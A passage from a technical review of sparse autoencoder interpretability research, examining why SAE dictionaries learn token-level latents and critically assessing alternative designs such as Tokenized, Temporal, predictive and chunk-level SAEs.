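Dooms and Wilhelm attribute token latents mainly to the frequency of words in the training text. Ma and colleagues point to the sparsity penalty, and Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, point to a loss that treats each position separately. If any of these explanations is right, a model could represent many concepts that its dictionaries don't show. But the model's own vectors hold a lot of information about the current token, so a dictionary full of token latents may accurately reflect what the model represents.

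### Common words dominate the training text

In OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages, Dooms and Wilhelm found many short sequences of tokens that were over a million times as common as an arbitrary sequence. An SAE that reconstructs the common sequences well will have a low average error even if it does badly on the rest.

A latent lowers the average loss by roughly the share of positions where it fires times the squared error it removes at each one. Suppose a latent for "the" fires on 5% of positions and removes 10 units of squared error each time. It lowers the average loss by 0.5 units. A latent for abandoned plans that fires on one position in 10,000 would have to remove 5,000 units each time to lower the loss as much.

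Dooms and Wilhelm ran single tokens through GPT-2 Small and measured how well the res-jb dictionaries reconstructed the resulting vectors in layers 5, 8 and 11. Tokens that were more common in OpenWebText had lower reconstruction error and activated fewer latents. Error also fell with frequency among the 92,000 most common pairs of tokens, though the trend was weaker. Pairs such as " of the" and " in the" had some of the lowest errors. Dooms and Wilhelm conclude that the dictionaries memorise common tokens.

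The trend fits the argument, but it has other possible causes. Squared error depends on a vector's length as well as on how closely the dictionary fits it, so common tokens would have lower errors if their vectors were shorter. GPT-2 also learned from text in which some words are much more common than others, so the model itself may represent common tokens more simply. A direct test would be to train the same dictionary on data that gives every token equal weight, then check whether token latents become rarer. Dooms and Wilhelm do not report such a test.

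Frequency alone doesn't explain why a dictionary would learn words rather than meanings. A latent for legal writing could fire on 1% of all positions, which is more often than almost any single word occurs. The argument therefore also needs Dooms and Wilhelm's stated premise that the last few tokens largely determine the vector at a position. They trained their own dictionaries on passages of 256 tokens, so only about one training position in 256 held a token with nothing before it. Frequent training on "the" helps a dictionary memorise it only if "the" has a similar vector in most of its contexts.

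Dooms and Wilhelm also expect the most common tokens to have their own latents and rarer tokens to share them. Very common words are scarce among the single-token latents in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, which seems to count against this, although the scarcity may be partly due to the complete-word rule that Cho and colleagues used.

### What a sparsity penalty keeps

Ma and colleagues use a simplified model to show how sparsity could favour a word over the reasoning that accompanies it. They write the vector for a piece of reasoning as

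$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The random vector $g$ represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. Its coordinates along $m$ further directions each have mean zero and variance $1/m$, so the varied component $b\,g$ has an average squared length of $b^2$.

The dictionary contains $v_1$ and all $m$ other directions, at right angles to one another, so it could rebuild $h$ perfectly. The code $z$ minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty:

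$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Because the directions are at right angles, the penalty acts on each coefficient separately. It moves every coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets any smaller than that to zero. The cue has one large coefficient, so it loses little. The varied component has $m$ coefficients with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{m}$, so as $m$ grows, most of them eventually fall below $\lambda/2$.

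The main theorem puts a limit on how much of the varied component survives:

$$\frac{\text{expected surviving squared length}}{b^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

The quantity $u$ is the cut-off divided by the typical size of a coefficient. The table applies the bound with a penalty ratio $\lambda/b$ of 0.2. The last column gives the exact expected share in the same model, which is lower than the bound.

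| Dimensions of the varied component | $u$ | Largest share that can survive | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 900 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the cue and the varied component start with the same average squared length. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.9, so it keeps 81% of its squared length however large $m$ is.

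Ma and colleagues also prove a version for TopK, in which the share that survives is at most $\frac{K}{m}(2\ln(2m) + 2)$, where $K$ is the number of active latents. The effect is weaker for TopK. With $K = 10$, the bound is about 0.19 for 900 dimensions and 0.38 for 400. For 100 dimensions it exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that $g$ has a mean of zero, which rules out from the start a direction shared by all passages about abandoned plans. If there were such a direction, it would be a fixed part of $h$, like $v_1$, and the penalty would affect it in the same way. With the same penalty, a coefficient of 0.5 on the shared direction would shrink to 0.4, preserving 64% of that component's squared length.

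The theorem also applies if $v_1$ stands for a concept instead of a word. For example, if $v_1$ is a direction for abandoning a plan and $g$ is the differences in wording, the theorem shows that sparsity keeps the concept and discards the words. It proves that an L1 penalty favours whatever stays constant across examples. Whether that is a word or a meaning depends on the language model.

Spreading $g$ evenly over all its directions is another strong assumption, and it contradicts the premise of SAEs that only a few of many possible concepts are present at once. Suppose the varied component still has 400 possible directions, but each passage uses only four of them, with coefficients of 0.5. Its squared length is still 1, but 64% of that survives, compared with about 1% when it is spread over all 400.

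A narrower version of the argument avoids both objections. If a concept has a direction but the model uses it only weakly, the penalty can remove it while keeping a strong cue. In the example above, the penalty sets any coefficient below 0.1 to zero. The theorem can't show whether real concept directions are that weak. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments and note that it applies to an idealised code, not the training of a real SAE.

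### Every position counts separately

The standard SAE loss is a sum over positions, with no term connecting one position to the next, so shuffling all the positions in the training data wouldn't change the total. SAE training often does shuffle them. For example, Dooms and Wilhelm collected vectors from 128,000 positions at a time and drew random batches of 4,096.

Lubana and colleagues describe the consequences in terms of Bayesian statistics. Minimising the loss is equivalent to finding the most probable codes given the data. The reconstruction error corresponds to the likelihood, and the sparsity penalty corresponds to the prior, which is what the method assumes about the codes before it sees any data. Because the penalty is a sum over positions, the prior is a product:

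$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda S(z_t)}$$

Here $z_t$ is the code at position $t$ and $S$ is the penalty. The prior is a product of identical terms, so the codes are independent and all come from the same distribution. Under this prior, a latent for mathematics is no more likely to be active at the next position if it was active at the previous 50. The expected number of active latents is also the same at the start of a document as at the end.

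Real activations violate both assumptions. Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to describe the activation vectors rises with position in the text. To test how well earlier vectors predict the current one, they projected the vector at each position onto the space spanned by the earlier vectors. With 500 tokens of context, the projection explained up to 80% of the variance.

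That figure is not the share of a vector that represents topic or meaning. In a model with 2,304-dimensional vectors, such as Gemma-2-2B, 500 random vectors would explain about 22% of another random vector. The earlier vectors can also help to reconstruct the current token because common words recur. A stretch of 500 tokens might contain "the" 25 times. Measuring only the first occurrence of each word would give a better estimate of how much of a vector comes from the wider context.

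Although the prior gives no advantage to latents that stay active through a passage, an SAE can still learn them if the evidence in the data is strong enough. For example, the context-binding latents that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma Scope stay active over long stretches of text.

Lubana and colleagues trained ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B and applied them to short stories. When they grouped positions in the stories by the similarity of their codes, the groups matched words rather than events. For example, occurrences of "and" from different parts of a story were grouped together. In a separate set of 50 stories with clearly marked events, two tokens from the same event generally did not have very similar codes.

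They also split the activations into a part that changes slowly through the text and a part that changes quickly, each with half of the energy. They compared each part with the SAE codes using centred kernel alignment, which is 1 when two sets of vectors have the same pattern of similarities between positions. The three dictionaries scored between 0.35 and 0.37 for the slow part and 0.54 for the fast part.

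The dictionaries probably still encode at least some of the slow part, because they explained 69% to 79% of the variance on web text, which would be difficult without information about context. They may encode context through a different latent at each word. In a mathematics paper, a latent for "the" in mathematics could fire at one position and a latent for "of" in mathematics at the next. Both would add a mathematical direction to the reconstruction, but the two codes would share no latents, so they would look unrelated. The independence explanation therefore fits token-in-context latents particularly well. It is less specific to plain token latents, because the fast part of the activations includes grammar and predictions as well as the identity of the word.

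### How close a vector stays to its token

One reason to think token latents come from the model is that each layer adds to the token's embedding in the residual stream rather than replacing it. The token's identity will therefore still be in the stream near the end of the model unless a later layer removes it.

Dooms and Wilhelm ran 38,000 prompts through several models and compared each layer's vector at the last position with the vectors that the same layer produces for single tokens with no context. In every model and layer, the average cosine similarity to the closest single-token vector was very high, and the prompt's own last token often ranked near the top by this measure.

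High cosines can be misleading because all the vectors in a layer may share a large common component. Ranking tokens by cosine is more informative, since a common component would raise the cosine for every token. At every layer, the prompt's last token ranked first in the vocabulary for more than 20% of prompts, ignoring capitalization and spaces. This was true even in Gemma 2B, whose vocabulary has about 256,000 items, so chance can't explain it. Context may still matter, since a different token could rank first for most prompts in some layers.

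This result is compatible with the finding that context explains up to 80% of a vector, because both measures include the part that all vectors share. Suppose a vector consists of three parts at right angles: the shared part, with a squared length of 50, one for the current token, with 30, and one for the context, with 20. The vector for the same token alone has the first two parts, so its cosine with the full vector is $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 0.89. Earlier vectors from the same passage have the first and third parts, so they can explain about 70% of the squared length, or more if the token has already occurred.

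Heap and colleagues found token latents in models with random weights, so a model's vectors can carry token identity even if the model has learned nothing. Token latents are therefore good evidence that token identity is in the vectors, but they don't show that the model uses it.

### Removing a token latent from the model

Cho and colleagues tested whether the model uses these latents by zero-ablation. They selected single-token latents by the match between decoder directions and token embeddings, then took these steps:

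1. They ran 4,096 passages of 128 tokens from OpenWebText through the model and found every position where a latent was active. They excluded latents with fewer than five such positions.
2. At each position they subtracted the latent's contribution, $f_i(x)\,d_i$, from the residual stream and ran the remaining layers.
3. They recorded the change in the logit of the latent's own token and averaged it over the positions.
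4. They did the same with control latents, drawn at random from the other latents in the dictionary, whose average activation was within a factor of two.
5. For each layer, they tested whether the single-token latents lowered the logit more than the controls did, and corrected for the 208 layers tested.

The table shows how many of the 178 layers with a significant difference belong to each dictionary. It also gives the median logit change and two measures explained below.

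| Model | Dictionary | Layers with a significant loss | Median logit change | Layers that disturb a later layer | Tokens that keep their rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.002 | 25 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.005 | 25 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.006 | 41 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.003 | 24 of 26 | 91% |
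| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.027 | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.374 | 10 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.003 | 11 of 32 | 96% |

Of the 30 layers without a significant loss, 24 are in Gemma-3-1B. Cho and colleagues attribute the weaker results in that model to smaller effects. Activation strength doesn't explain the difference from the controls. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference held even among the quarter of latents with the weakest activations.

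The typical effect is small, however. A logit change of −0.002 lowers a token's odds by about 0.2%. The median effect is substantial only in Llama-3.1-8B, where the odds fall by about 31%. The averages are larger than the medians because some latents matter much more than others. Across all six models, the average logit change was −0.52 for latents tied to numbers, −0.22 for function words and −0.06 for ordinary nouns.

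The controls were also easy to outperform. Cho and colleagues measured their effects at the same positions and on the same token as those of the single-token latents. A random latent in a sparse dictionary is usually inactive at any given position, and subtracting an inactive latent changes nothing. In most dictionaries, the median effect of the controls was almost exactly zero. A stricter comparison would use other latents that are active at the same positions.

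It's also unclear what the logit measures. At the word "Manhattan", the model is predicting the next word, so the logit for "Manhattan" reflects how strongly it expects the word to be repeated. A fall in this logit doesn't show that the model needed the latent to predict "Project". Measuring the ablation's effect on the logit for "Project" would be more informative.

### Early and late layers

Cho and colleagues report that ablation lowers the token's logit more in late layers than in early ones. In Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, the average change was −0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.26 in the last quarter. With BatchTopK, the averages were −0.006 and −0.18.

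They measured the effect on later layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate layer as if the model ended there. Ablating early latents disturbed later layers 4 to 16 times as much in total as ablating late latents did. They concluded that later layers build on the early latents, while late latents act directly on the output.

The first part of this conclusion is uncertain because an early layer has more layers after it. In a model with 26 layers, a layer in the first quarter is followed by about 22 others on average, and one in the last quarter by two or three. If the total is a sum over later layers, this difference alone would make the total for early layers about nine times the total for late ones. Comparing the disturbance per later layer would be fairer.

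The rise in the logit effect doesn't occur in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average change was largest in layer 1, at −1.83, and its magnitude never exceeded 0.56 in the last ten layers. This difference could come from the models' output matrices. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed and predict tokens, so a late latent that matches the embedding of "al" will also promote "al" as the next word. Llama-3.1-8B uses separate matrices, so a match with the input embedding doesn't guarantee this effect.

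Some of the late latents in Gemma may therefore predict a token rather than recognise it. The two "al" latents in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B could be examples, since their labels would also fit latents that fire on "et" and promote "al". Removing the Gemma Scope latent lowered the logit for "al" by 0.38, and removing the BatchTopK one lowered it by 2.72.

### Are Llama Scope's token latents redundant?

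The last column of the table shows how often a token kept its rank in the logit lens of the same layer after the ablation. Cho and colleagues count the rank as kept if its average is no worse than about twice its earlier value. Tokens kept their rank for 96% to 98% of the latents in Llama Scope and 62% to 71% in most of the other dictionaries. They conclude that Llama Scope's token latents are locally redundant, meaning that other latents compensate when one is removed. Ablations in Llama Scope also disturbed later layers much less often.

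The model does no further computation between the ablation and a reading in the same layer, so it cannot have compensated for the ablation. If a token keeps its rank, that shows only that the rest of the vector supports it about as well as before. The token might also have ranked poorly before the ablation, since a fall from 10,000th to 19,000th would count as no loss.

Another possible explanation is that Llama-3.1-8B has separate input and output matrices. Cho and colleagues chose latents by their match with the input matrix, but the logit lens uses the output matrix. Subtracting a direction that matches "import" in the input matrix may therefore hardly change the rank of "import" in the logit lens, even if no other latent represents it. Llama-3.1-8B also has by far the largest median change in the final logit, which is hard to reconcile with its token latents being redundant. Both models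 with Llama Scope dictionaries are Llama models, so these results can't separate the effect of the dictionary from that of the model.

Comparisons within one model give better evidence that training matters. Cho and colleagues paired latents for the same token from Gemma Scope and BatchTopK dictionaries, giving 627 pairs. Removing the BatchTopK latent lowered the token's rank by 278 places on average, while removing the Gemma Scope latent lowered it by 196. The two latents disturbed a similar number of later layers, differing by at most two, in 93% of pairs for tokens from code and mathematics but only 29% of pairs for function words.

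The clearest result comes from layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, where they compared dictionaries of the same width with different levels of sparsity:

| Activation rule | Active latents per token | Average logit change |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 25 | −0.152 |
| TopK | 50 | −0.094 |
| TopK | 75 | −0.060 |
| TopK | 100 | −0.036 |
| JumpReLU | 14 | −0.041 |
| JumpReLU | 26 | −0.039 |
| JumpReLU | 95 | −0.043 |

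With TopK, each token latent has more effect when fewer latents can be active, plausibly because a tight limit concentrates the token's information in one latent instead of spreading it across several. JumpReLU shows no such trend. All seven rows use the same language model and layer, so the differences come from how the dictionaries were built.

The comparison between JumpReLU and TopK is less conclusive. On 142 matched tokens, JumpReLU latents lowered the token's average rank by 311 places, compared with 200 for TopK latents. But by the logit measure in the table, TopK has the larger effect at three of its four settings.

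### Did the selection guarantee the result?

Cho and colleagues selected latents whose decoder directions point towards a token's embedding, then measured the effect on that token's logit. In Gemma, where the same matrix does both jobs, subtracting such a direction lowers the logit almost automatically. Leaving aside a final rescaling, the direct effect on the logit is

$$\Delta_t \approx -f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot E_t$$

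and the selection rule favours latents with a large $d_i \cdot E_t$. In the last layer there is no other route to the output. That is also where the result for Gemma Scope on Gemma-2-2B is most significant, so it says little about how the model uses the latent.

To answer this objection, they looked for control latents that match the embedding equally well but don't count as single-token latents. Across five layers of Gemma-2-2B, they found 315, each with a cosine within 0.02 of that of its paired latent. The median logit change was +0.00004 for these controls and −0.0032 for the 590 single-token latents. The difference was significant in four of the five layers. In the remaining layer, which had only 11 controls, the difference was reversed. Among these controls, a closer match with the embedding did not predict a larger effect.

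This is a reasonable reply, but the controls may again have been mostly inactive at the positions tested. By the formula, the direct effect is zero whenever $f_i(x)$ is zero, however well the direction matches. Controls matched on both direction and activation at the same positions would separate the two explanations.

Single-token latents had a stronger effect than controls in eight of nine layers, but close matches were rare, so Cho and colleagues used the nearest available controls for this comparison. The evidence is strongest in the later layers of Gemma-2-2B. In layer 24, the average change was −0.475 for single-token latents and −0.035 for controls. In Llama-3.1-8B, the matching was poor, with a median difference in cosine of 0.51. Even so, the controls in layer 1 had 69% as much effect as the single-token latents, so better-matched controls might have had just as much.

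However, the selection rule guarantees less in Llama because its matrices are separate, so the large effect in layer 1 suggests that later layers do use the token's direction. This still doesn't show that the latent is a natural unit of the model, because any method that removed the same direction from the vector would have the same effect, whatever had caused the dictionary to learn it.

### How both accounts can be true

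Token latents seem to depend on both the model and the way dictionaries are trained. The TopK results and the scores for GPT-2 Small suggest that different dictionaries for the same layer can have different latents, so the model alone probably doesn't determine them. Heap and colleagues found clear differences in token entropy between trained and random Pythia models, whereas the same recipe would give similar results on any model if dictionary training alone determined the latents.

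The explanations based on training also depend on facts about the model. Word frequency matters only if a word has a similar vector in different contexts. The sparsity theorem applies only to concepts that have no strong direction of their own. Treating positions separately is a disadvantage only if the model spreads useful information over many of them.

The two accounts can both be true if the model represents both words and concepts, with different strengths. Suppose that when a writer changes course, the vector contains a "wait" direction with a coefficient of 1 and an "abandoned plan" direction with a coefficient of 0.15, at right angles to each other. With a penalty $\lambda$ of 0.2, the "wait" latent keeps a coefficient of 0.9, while the concept latent keeps only 0.05, or 11% of its squared length, and could easily go unnoticed. With a penalty of 0.05, the concept latent keeps 0.125,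 or 69% of its squared length, so this dictionary shows the concept much more clearly even though the model is the same.

This reconciliation works only for concepts that have a direction at individual positions. If a model represents a change of plan through a pattern across many tokens, a dictionary that encodes one position at a time won't learn a latent for it, even with a weaker penalty. That may be why the passage-level latent in *Beyond Token Scale* was much better than the token-level ones at detecting backtracking that had no cue words. Averaging could also have strengthened a weak direction present at many positions.

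## Can a dictionary be trained to separate token identity from context?

If training is partly responsible for token latents, a different training method should produce fewer of them. Researchers have tried four main designs. The first stores a fixed vector for each token separately from the dictionary, and the second rewards latents for staying active from one token to the next. The third subtracts what can be predicted from the earlier text, and the fourth encodes a whole passage at once.

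### A lookup table for tokens

The Tokenized SAE of Dooms and Wilhelm has a table with one vector for each vocabulary item. The encoder works as usual, but the decoder adds the table's vector for the current token $t$:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

At the word "wait", the reconstruction always includes the table's "wait" vector, so the latents only have to supply the rest. Each table entry starts as half the vector the model produces for that token alone, and training adjusts it. An entry changes only when its token occurs, so Dooms and Wilhelm gave the table a learning rate up to 100 times that of the other weights.

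In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, Tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active latents. Across layers 5 to 11, they reached the final quality of ordinary TopK dictionaries 6 to 10 times faster. In Pythia-1.4B, replacing the real activations in layer 12 with a Tokenized SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 4.5%, compared with 7.6% for an ordinary dictionary. In layer 20, the increases were 12.1% and 15.5%. The Pythia dictionaries had only a short training run.

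The table adds at most 5% to the training time but makes the dictionary much larger. An ordinary dictionary with 12,288 latents stores about 25,000 vectors in its encoder and decoder, and the table adds another 50,000, one for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary. In a longer post on the method, Dooms and Wilhelm report that 10% to 50% of the latents in layers 5 to 10 never fired usefully, up to twice as many as with TopK.

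A commenter on the post argued that a fair baseline should have about 50,000 extra latents to match the table. Dooms and Wilhelm replied that a Tokenized SAE with about 6,000 latents had beaten an ordinary one with about 49,000. But the larger SAE had trained on only 130 million tokens and was still improving slightly faster at the end of training.

Fewer than 5% of the latents in the Tokenized SAEs fired on any single token by itself, compared with 76% in res-jb. The dictionaries differ in other ways too, but part of this difference follows from the design of Tokenized SAEs. Their lookup table is initialized from the model's vectors for isolated tokens, and the unigram test uses those same vectors as input, so the latents have little left to reconstruct.

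The blind rating of 20 latents per dictionary is less circular. Each latent gets a score from 1 to 5 for complexity and another for consistency, where a consistency score of 1 means no clear pattern and 5 means no exceptions.

| Dictionary | Complexity, no table | Complexity, with table | Consistency, no table | Consistency, with table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.1 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

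The rise in complexity is large for both types, although a mistake apparently left the ReLU dictionary's table at its starting values. But a score of 3 is only the middle of the scale. Dooms and Wilhelm also list 26 latents from the TopK version, taken almost in order from the start of the dictionary. Seventeen respond to word fragments or short patterns, such as "feet" or "meters" after a number. Only one follows an overall theme, film plots.

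A fixed vector for each token can represent only the token's average effect. In the earlier example, the token accounted for a third of the variance of a latent for "the" in mathematics, so the table can replace only that third. The dictionary could represent the rest with a general mathematics latent, or it could keep a latent for "the" in mathematics. Dooms and Wilhelm expected fewer latents of the second kind but had not tested this.

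Token identity also remains in the reconstruction. After training, for 128-token prompts, the table entry closest to the model's vector at the last token matched that token 98% of the time in layer 5 and 88% in layer 10. This can help someone trace a computation through the model, because the meaning of each table entry is known in advance.

The encoder still reads the unaltered vector, so a latent can depend on the word "wait". The same commenter suggested subtracting the table's vector before encoding. Dooms and Wilhelm had already tried something similar, removing the single-token directions from the encoder. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge normally fires on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" when the context fits, but after the removal such latents tended not to. Token identity is part of the evidence that a text mentions the bridge, so removing it can also weaken a concept latent.

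### Rewarding latents that stay active

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the observation that a text's subject usually changes slowly, while its grammar changes from word to word. They call the first fifth of the dictionary "high-level" and the rest "low-level", and they train both with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_{\text{high}} \rVert_2^2 + \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_{\text{all}} \rVert_2^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}$$

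The first term trains the high-level latents to rebuild the vector on their own. The second trains the whole dictionary to rebuild it, so the low-level latents learn what the high-level ones leave out. The third is a contrastive loss, which compares the high-level code $z_t$ at one position with the code at the previous position. For a batch of $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(j)})}} + \text{the same term with the roles reversed}$$

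where $s$ is cosine similarity. Suppose a batch has two pairs, with a similarity of 0.9 between true neighbours and 0.1 between tokens from different pairs. Each direction then contributes a loss of 0.37. If every code were identical, it would contribute 0.69. A latent that is always on therefore doesn't help. The loss favours latents that stay on within a passage and differ between passages.

Bhalla and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 latents on middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They ran exam questions through each model and trained simple classifiers on the codes, limiting some classifiers to 1 to 20 latents. The classifiers had to predict the subject of the exam, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on the first two tasks and about as well on the third. They also beat Matryoshka SAEs,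 which use the first two loss terms but not the contrastive one. Results were similar on Wikipedia and general web text.

Temporal SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as the other two types. They explained 94% of the variance in Pythia, compared with 95% for the other two, and 75% in Gemma, compared with 75% and 76%.

Bhalla and colleagues also tested variants of the Temporal SAE on Pythia. The table shows the change in classifier accuracy from the standard version, in percentage points.

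| Change to the recipe | Exam subject | Which question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random recent token instead of the previous one | −2 | +11 | −10 |
| Make half of the latents high-level | +2 | +9 | −8 |
| Make a tenth of the latents high-level | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Replace the contrastive loss with a simple similarity loss | −7 | −10 | +1 |

In the first row, comparing tokens further apart made it much easier to tell which question a token came from, but no easier to recognize the question's subject. This suggests that information that persists across tokens does not necessarily capture meaning.

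The separation is also incomplete. When each group was tested alone, the high-level latents predicted part of speech about as well as the low-level ones. The first loss term makes this likely because it requires the high-level latents to rebuild the whole vector, including information about the current token. A latent's being in the high-level group is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't depend on the current token.

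Bhalla and colleagues joined several unrelated texts and found that some latents that fired on one text kept firing in the next. They suggest that the model retains information about the earlier text. The encoder reads one position at a time, so the model's vectors must contain some trace of that text. But the contrastive loss trains latents to detect even faint traces of earlier text, whether or not the model still uses them.

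### Subtracting what the context predicts

Lubana and colleagues built the context directly into the encoder. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each vector into a part that earlier text predicts and a new part:

$$x_t \approx D\,z_{p,t} + D\,z_{n,t}, \qquad z_{n,t} = \sigma\!\left(D^{\top}(x_t - D\,z_{p,t})\right)$$

$D$ is a dictionary shared by both parts. The method has three steps:

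1. An attention layer compares the current vector with the earlier ones and takes a weighted average of their codes. This average is the predictable code $z_{p,t}$.
2. The method subtracts the predictable part from the current vector.
3. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK rule encodes what is left, which gives the new code $z_{n,t}$.

Training minimises the error of the two parts together and makes only the new code sparse. The name "predictable" is slightly imprecise, because the current vector affects which earlier positions the attention layer uses. At the second "the" in a sentence, the layer could select the first "the", and the predictable part would then include token identity.

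On Gemma-2-2B, the method explained 73% to 79% of the variance, about the same as BatchTopK. The predictable part made up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction by length but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance by itself. A large component that hardly changes between positions would produce both results. The predictable code was also more similar to the slowly changing half of the activations (0.75) than the new code was (0.19). For the quickly changing half, the scores were nearly reversed.

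One test by Lubana and colleagues uses garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards a wrong interpretation. In "The old man the boat", most people first read "old man" as a noun phrase, but "man" is the verb. They had GPT-5 write 50 such sentences and 50 controls without the ambiguity, such as "The sailors man the boat". They averaged the codes over the subject, the verb and the object, then measured how similar these averages were.

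They reasoned that the model can't resolve the ambiguity until it reads the object, so a code that reflects this should keep both readings open. The verb should then be about as similar to the subject in the garden-path sentences as in the controls, and more similar to the object than to the subject. The predictable code gave nearly the same similarities in both sets of sentences, while those for ordinary SAE codes and the new code differed sharply between the sets.

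Lubana and colleagues conclude that the predictable code captures the correct structure. But a code that changes slowly would have similar values at neighbouring words regardless of their grammar, so its stability doesn't show that it represents the structure. The controls also replace "old" with "sailors", which would change any code that tracks words. Comparing "The sailors man the boat" with "The pirates man the boat" would show how much SAE codes change when neither sentence is ambiguous.

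Training is less reliable than for an ordinary SAE. The new part sometimes dominated and the predictable part went unused. This happened often in Llama until the researchers switched from TopK to BatchTopK. In a Llama layer about 81% of the way through the model, the predictable part never became dominant.

The main drawback for anyone looking for concept latents is that the predictable code isn't sparse. Many entries can be active at once, so although the method separates out a good deal of context, it doesn't produce a short list of latents that could be named as individual concepts. The labelled examples that Lubana and colleagues publish come from the new code, whose latents fire on cue phrases much as ordinary latents do.

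### One code for a whole passage

The chunk-level dictionaries in *Beyond Token Scale* encode the average of the vectors in a passage, or chunk, of $L$ tokens:

$$\mu_A = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} h_t$$

Mean-Chunk, the version that did best on backtracking, learns to rebuild this average. Cross-Chunk learns to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk $B$ from the same document, and the reverse:

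$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \lVert \hat{x}(\mu_A) - \mu_A \rVert_2^2 \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{x}(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \hat{x}(\mu_B) - \mu_A \rVert_2^2\right)$$

A third version, Joint-Chunk, does both. The chunks were 32 to 512 tokens long, and the language model processed each one separately, so the first chunk could not influence the second chunk's vectors. All the dictionaries had 65,536 latents, with an average of 128 active at once, and were trained on the same billion tokens of text.

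Averaging over a chunk strengthens directions that are active at many positions relative to those active at only a few. Suppose that "wait" appears once in a 128-token chunk and contributes 8 units along its own direction, while a backtracking direction contributes 1 unit at each of 40 positions. At the word itself, the token is eight times as strong as the concept. In the average, the token contributes 8/128 ≈ 0.06 and the concept 40/128 ≈ 0.31, so the concept is five times as strong. Very common words also matter less because they add nearly the same amount to every average. "The", for example, occurs about six times in most chunks of this length, and the decoder's offset can supply that nearly constant amount without a latent.

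This may be why 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's latents passed the census of apparent concepts, about twice the share for BatchTopK. The share was between 29.5% and 34.4% in three other settings of Joint-Chunk, so the increase doesn't depend on one choice of loss. Mean-Chunk detected backtracking without cue words 66% of the time, compared with under 5% for the token-level dictionaries. The 66% figure comes from 100 passages, so its 95% interval is about 56% to 75%.

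That comparison favours Mean-Chunk in one respect. The passages that kept cue words but removed the reasoning had to contain words that strongly activated the BatchTopK and Temporal latents, but no one chose words because they strongly activated the Mean-Chunk latents.

BatchTopK's low combined score is partly due to the scoring rule, which counted a token-level latent as detecting backtracking if its activation passed a cut-off at any single position. When the researchers scored averages over 128-token chunks instead and reset the cut-offs, BatchTopK found 31 percentage points fewer of the original backtracking passages but correctly rejected 24 points more of the passages that had only the cue words. The gap on passages without cue words is harder to explain by the scoring rule, because BatchTopK became worse at finding even the original passages when the rule changed.

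The paper's label scores are weaker evidence because the explainer was instructed to describe a topic, style or purpose shared by whole passages, and not to look for a trigger word. These instructions ruled out the correct label for a latent that fires on the word "wait".

The retrieval test used each dictionary to match a passage with another from the same document, out of 749 candidates of equal length. The matching passage shared few words with the query. Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for Temporal, the best token-level dictionary. Random guessing would put it there 0.7% of the time.

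Cross-Chunk had an advantage here because its training task was nearly the same as the test. Two passages from one document also share a language, a format and a source, and most of the other 748 candidates won't share all three. A separate test on scientific papers, which holds the format roughly constant, measured how often a paper's nearest neighbours came from the same field, such as physics or economics. Cross-Chunk scored 70.6%, BatchTopK 66.7% and Mean-Chunk 66.6%. The two tests use different scales, but in the second, Cross-Chunk was only modestly better than BatchTopK at recognising subjects, and Mean-Chunk was no better.

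The main drawback of averaging is that it discards position. The average is the same whatever order the vectors are in, so an active backtracking latent shows that a change of plan occurred somewhere in the chunk but not at which word. Averaging also dilutes brief concepts, such as a single mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in 512 tokens, just as it dilutes a single "wait". Shorter chunks reduce both problems, but they also give individual words more weight in the average.

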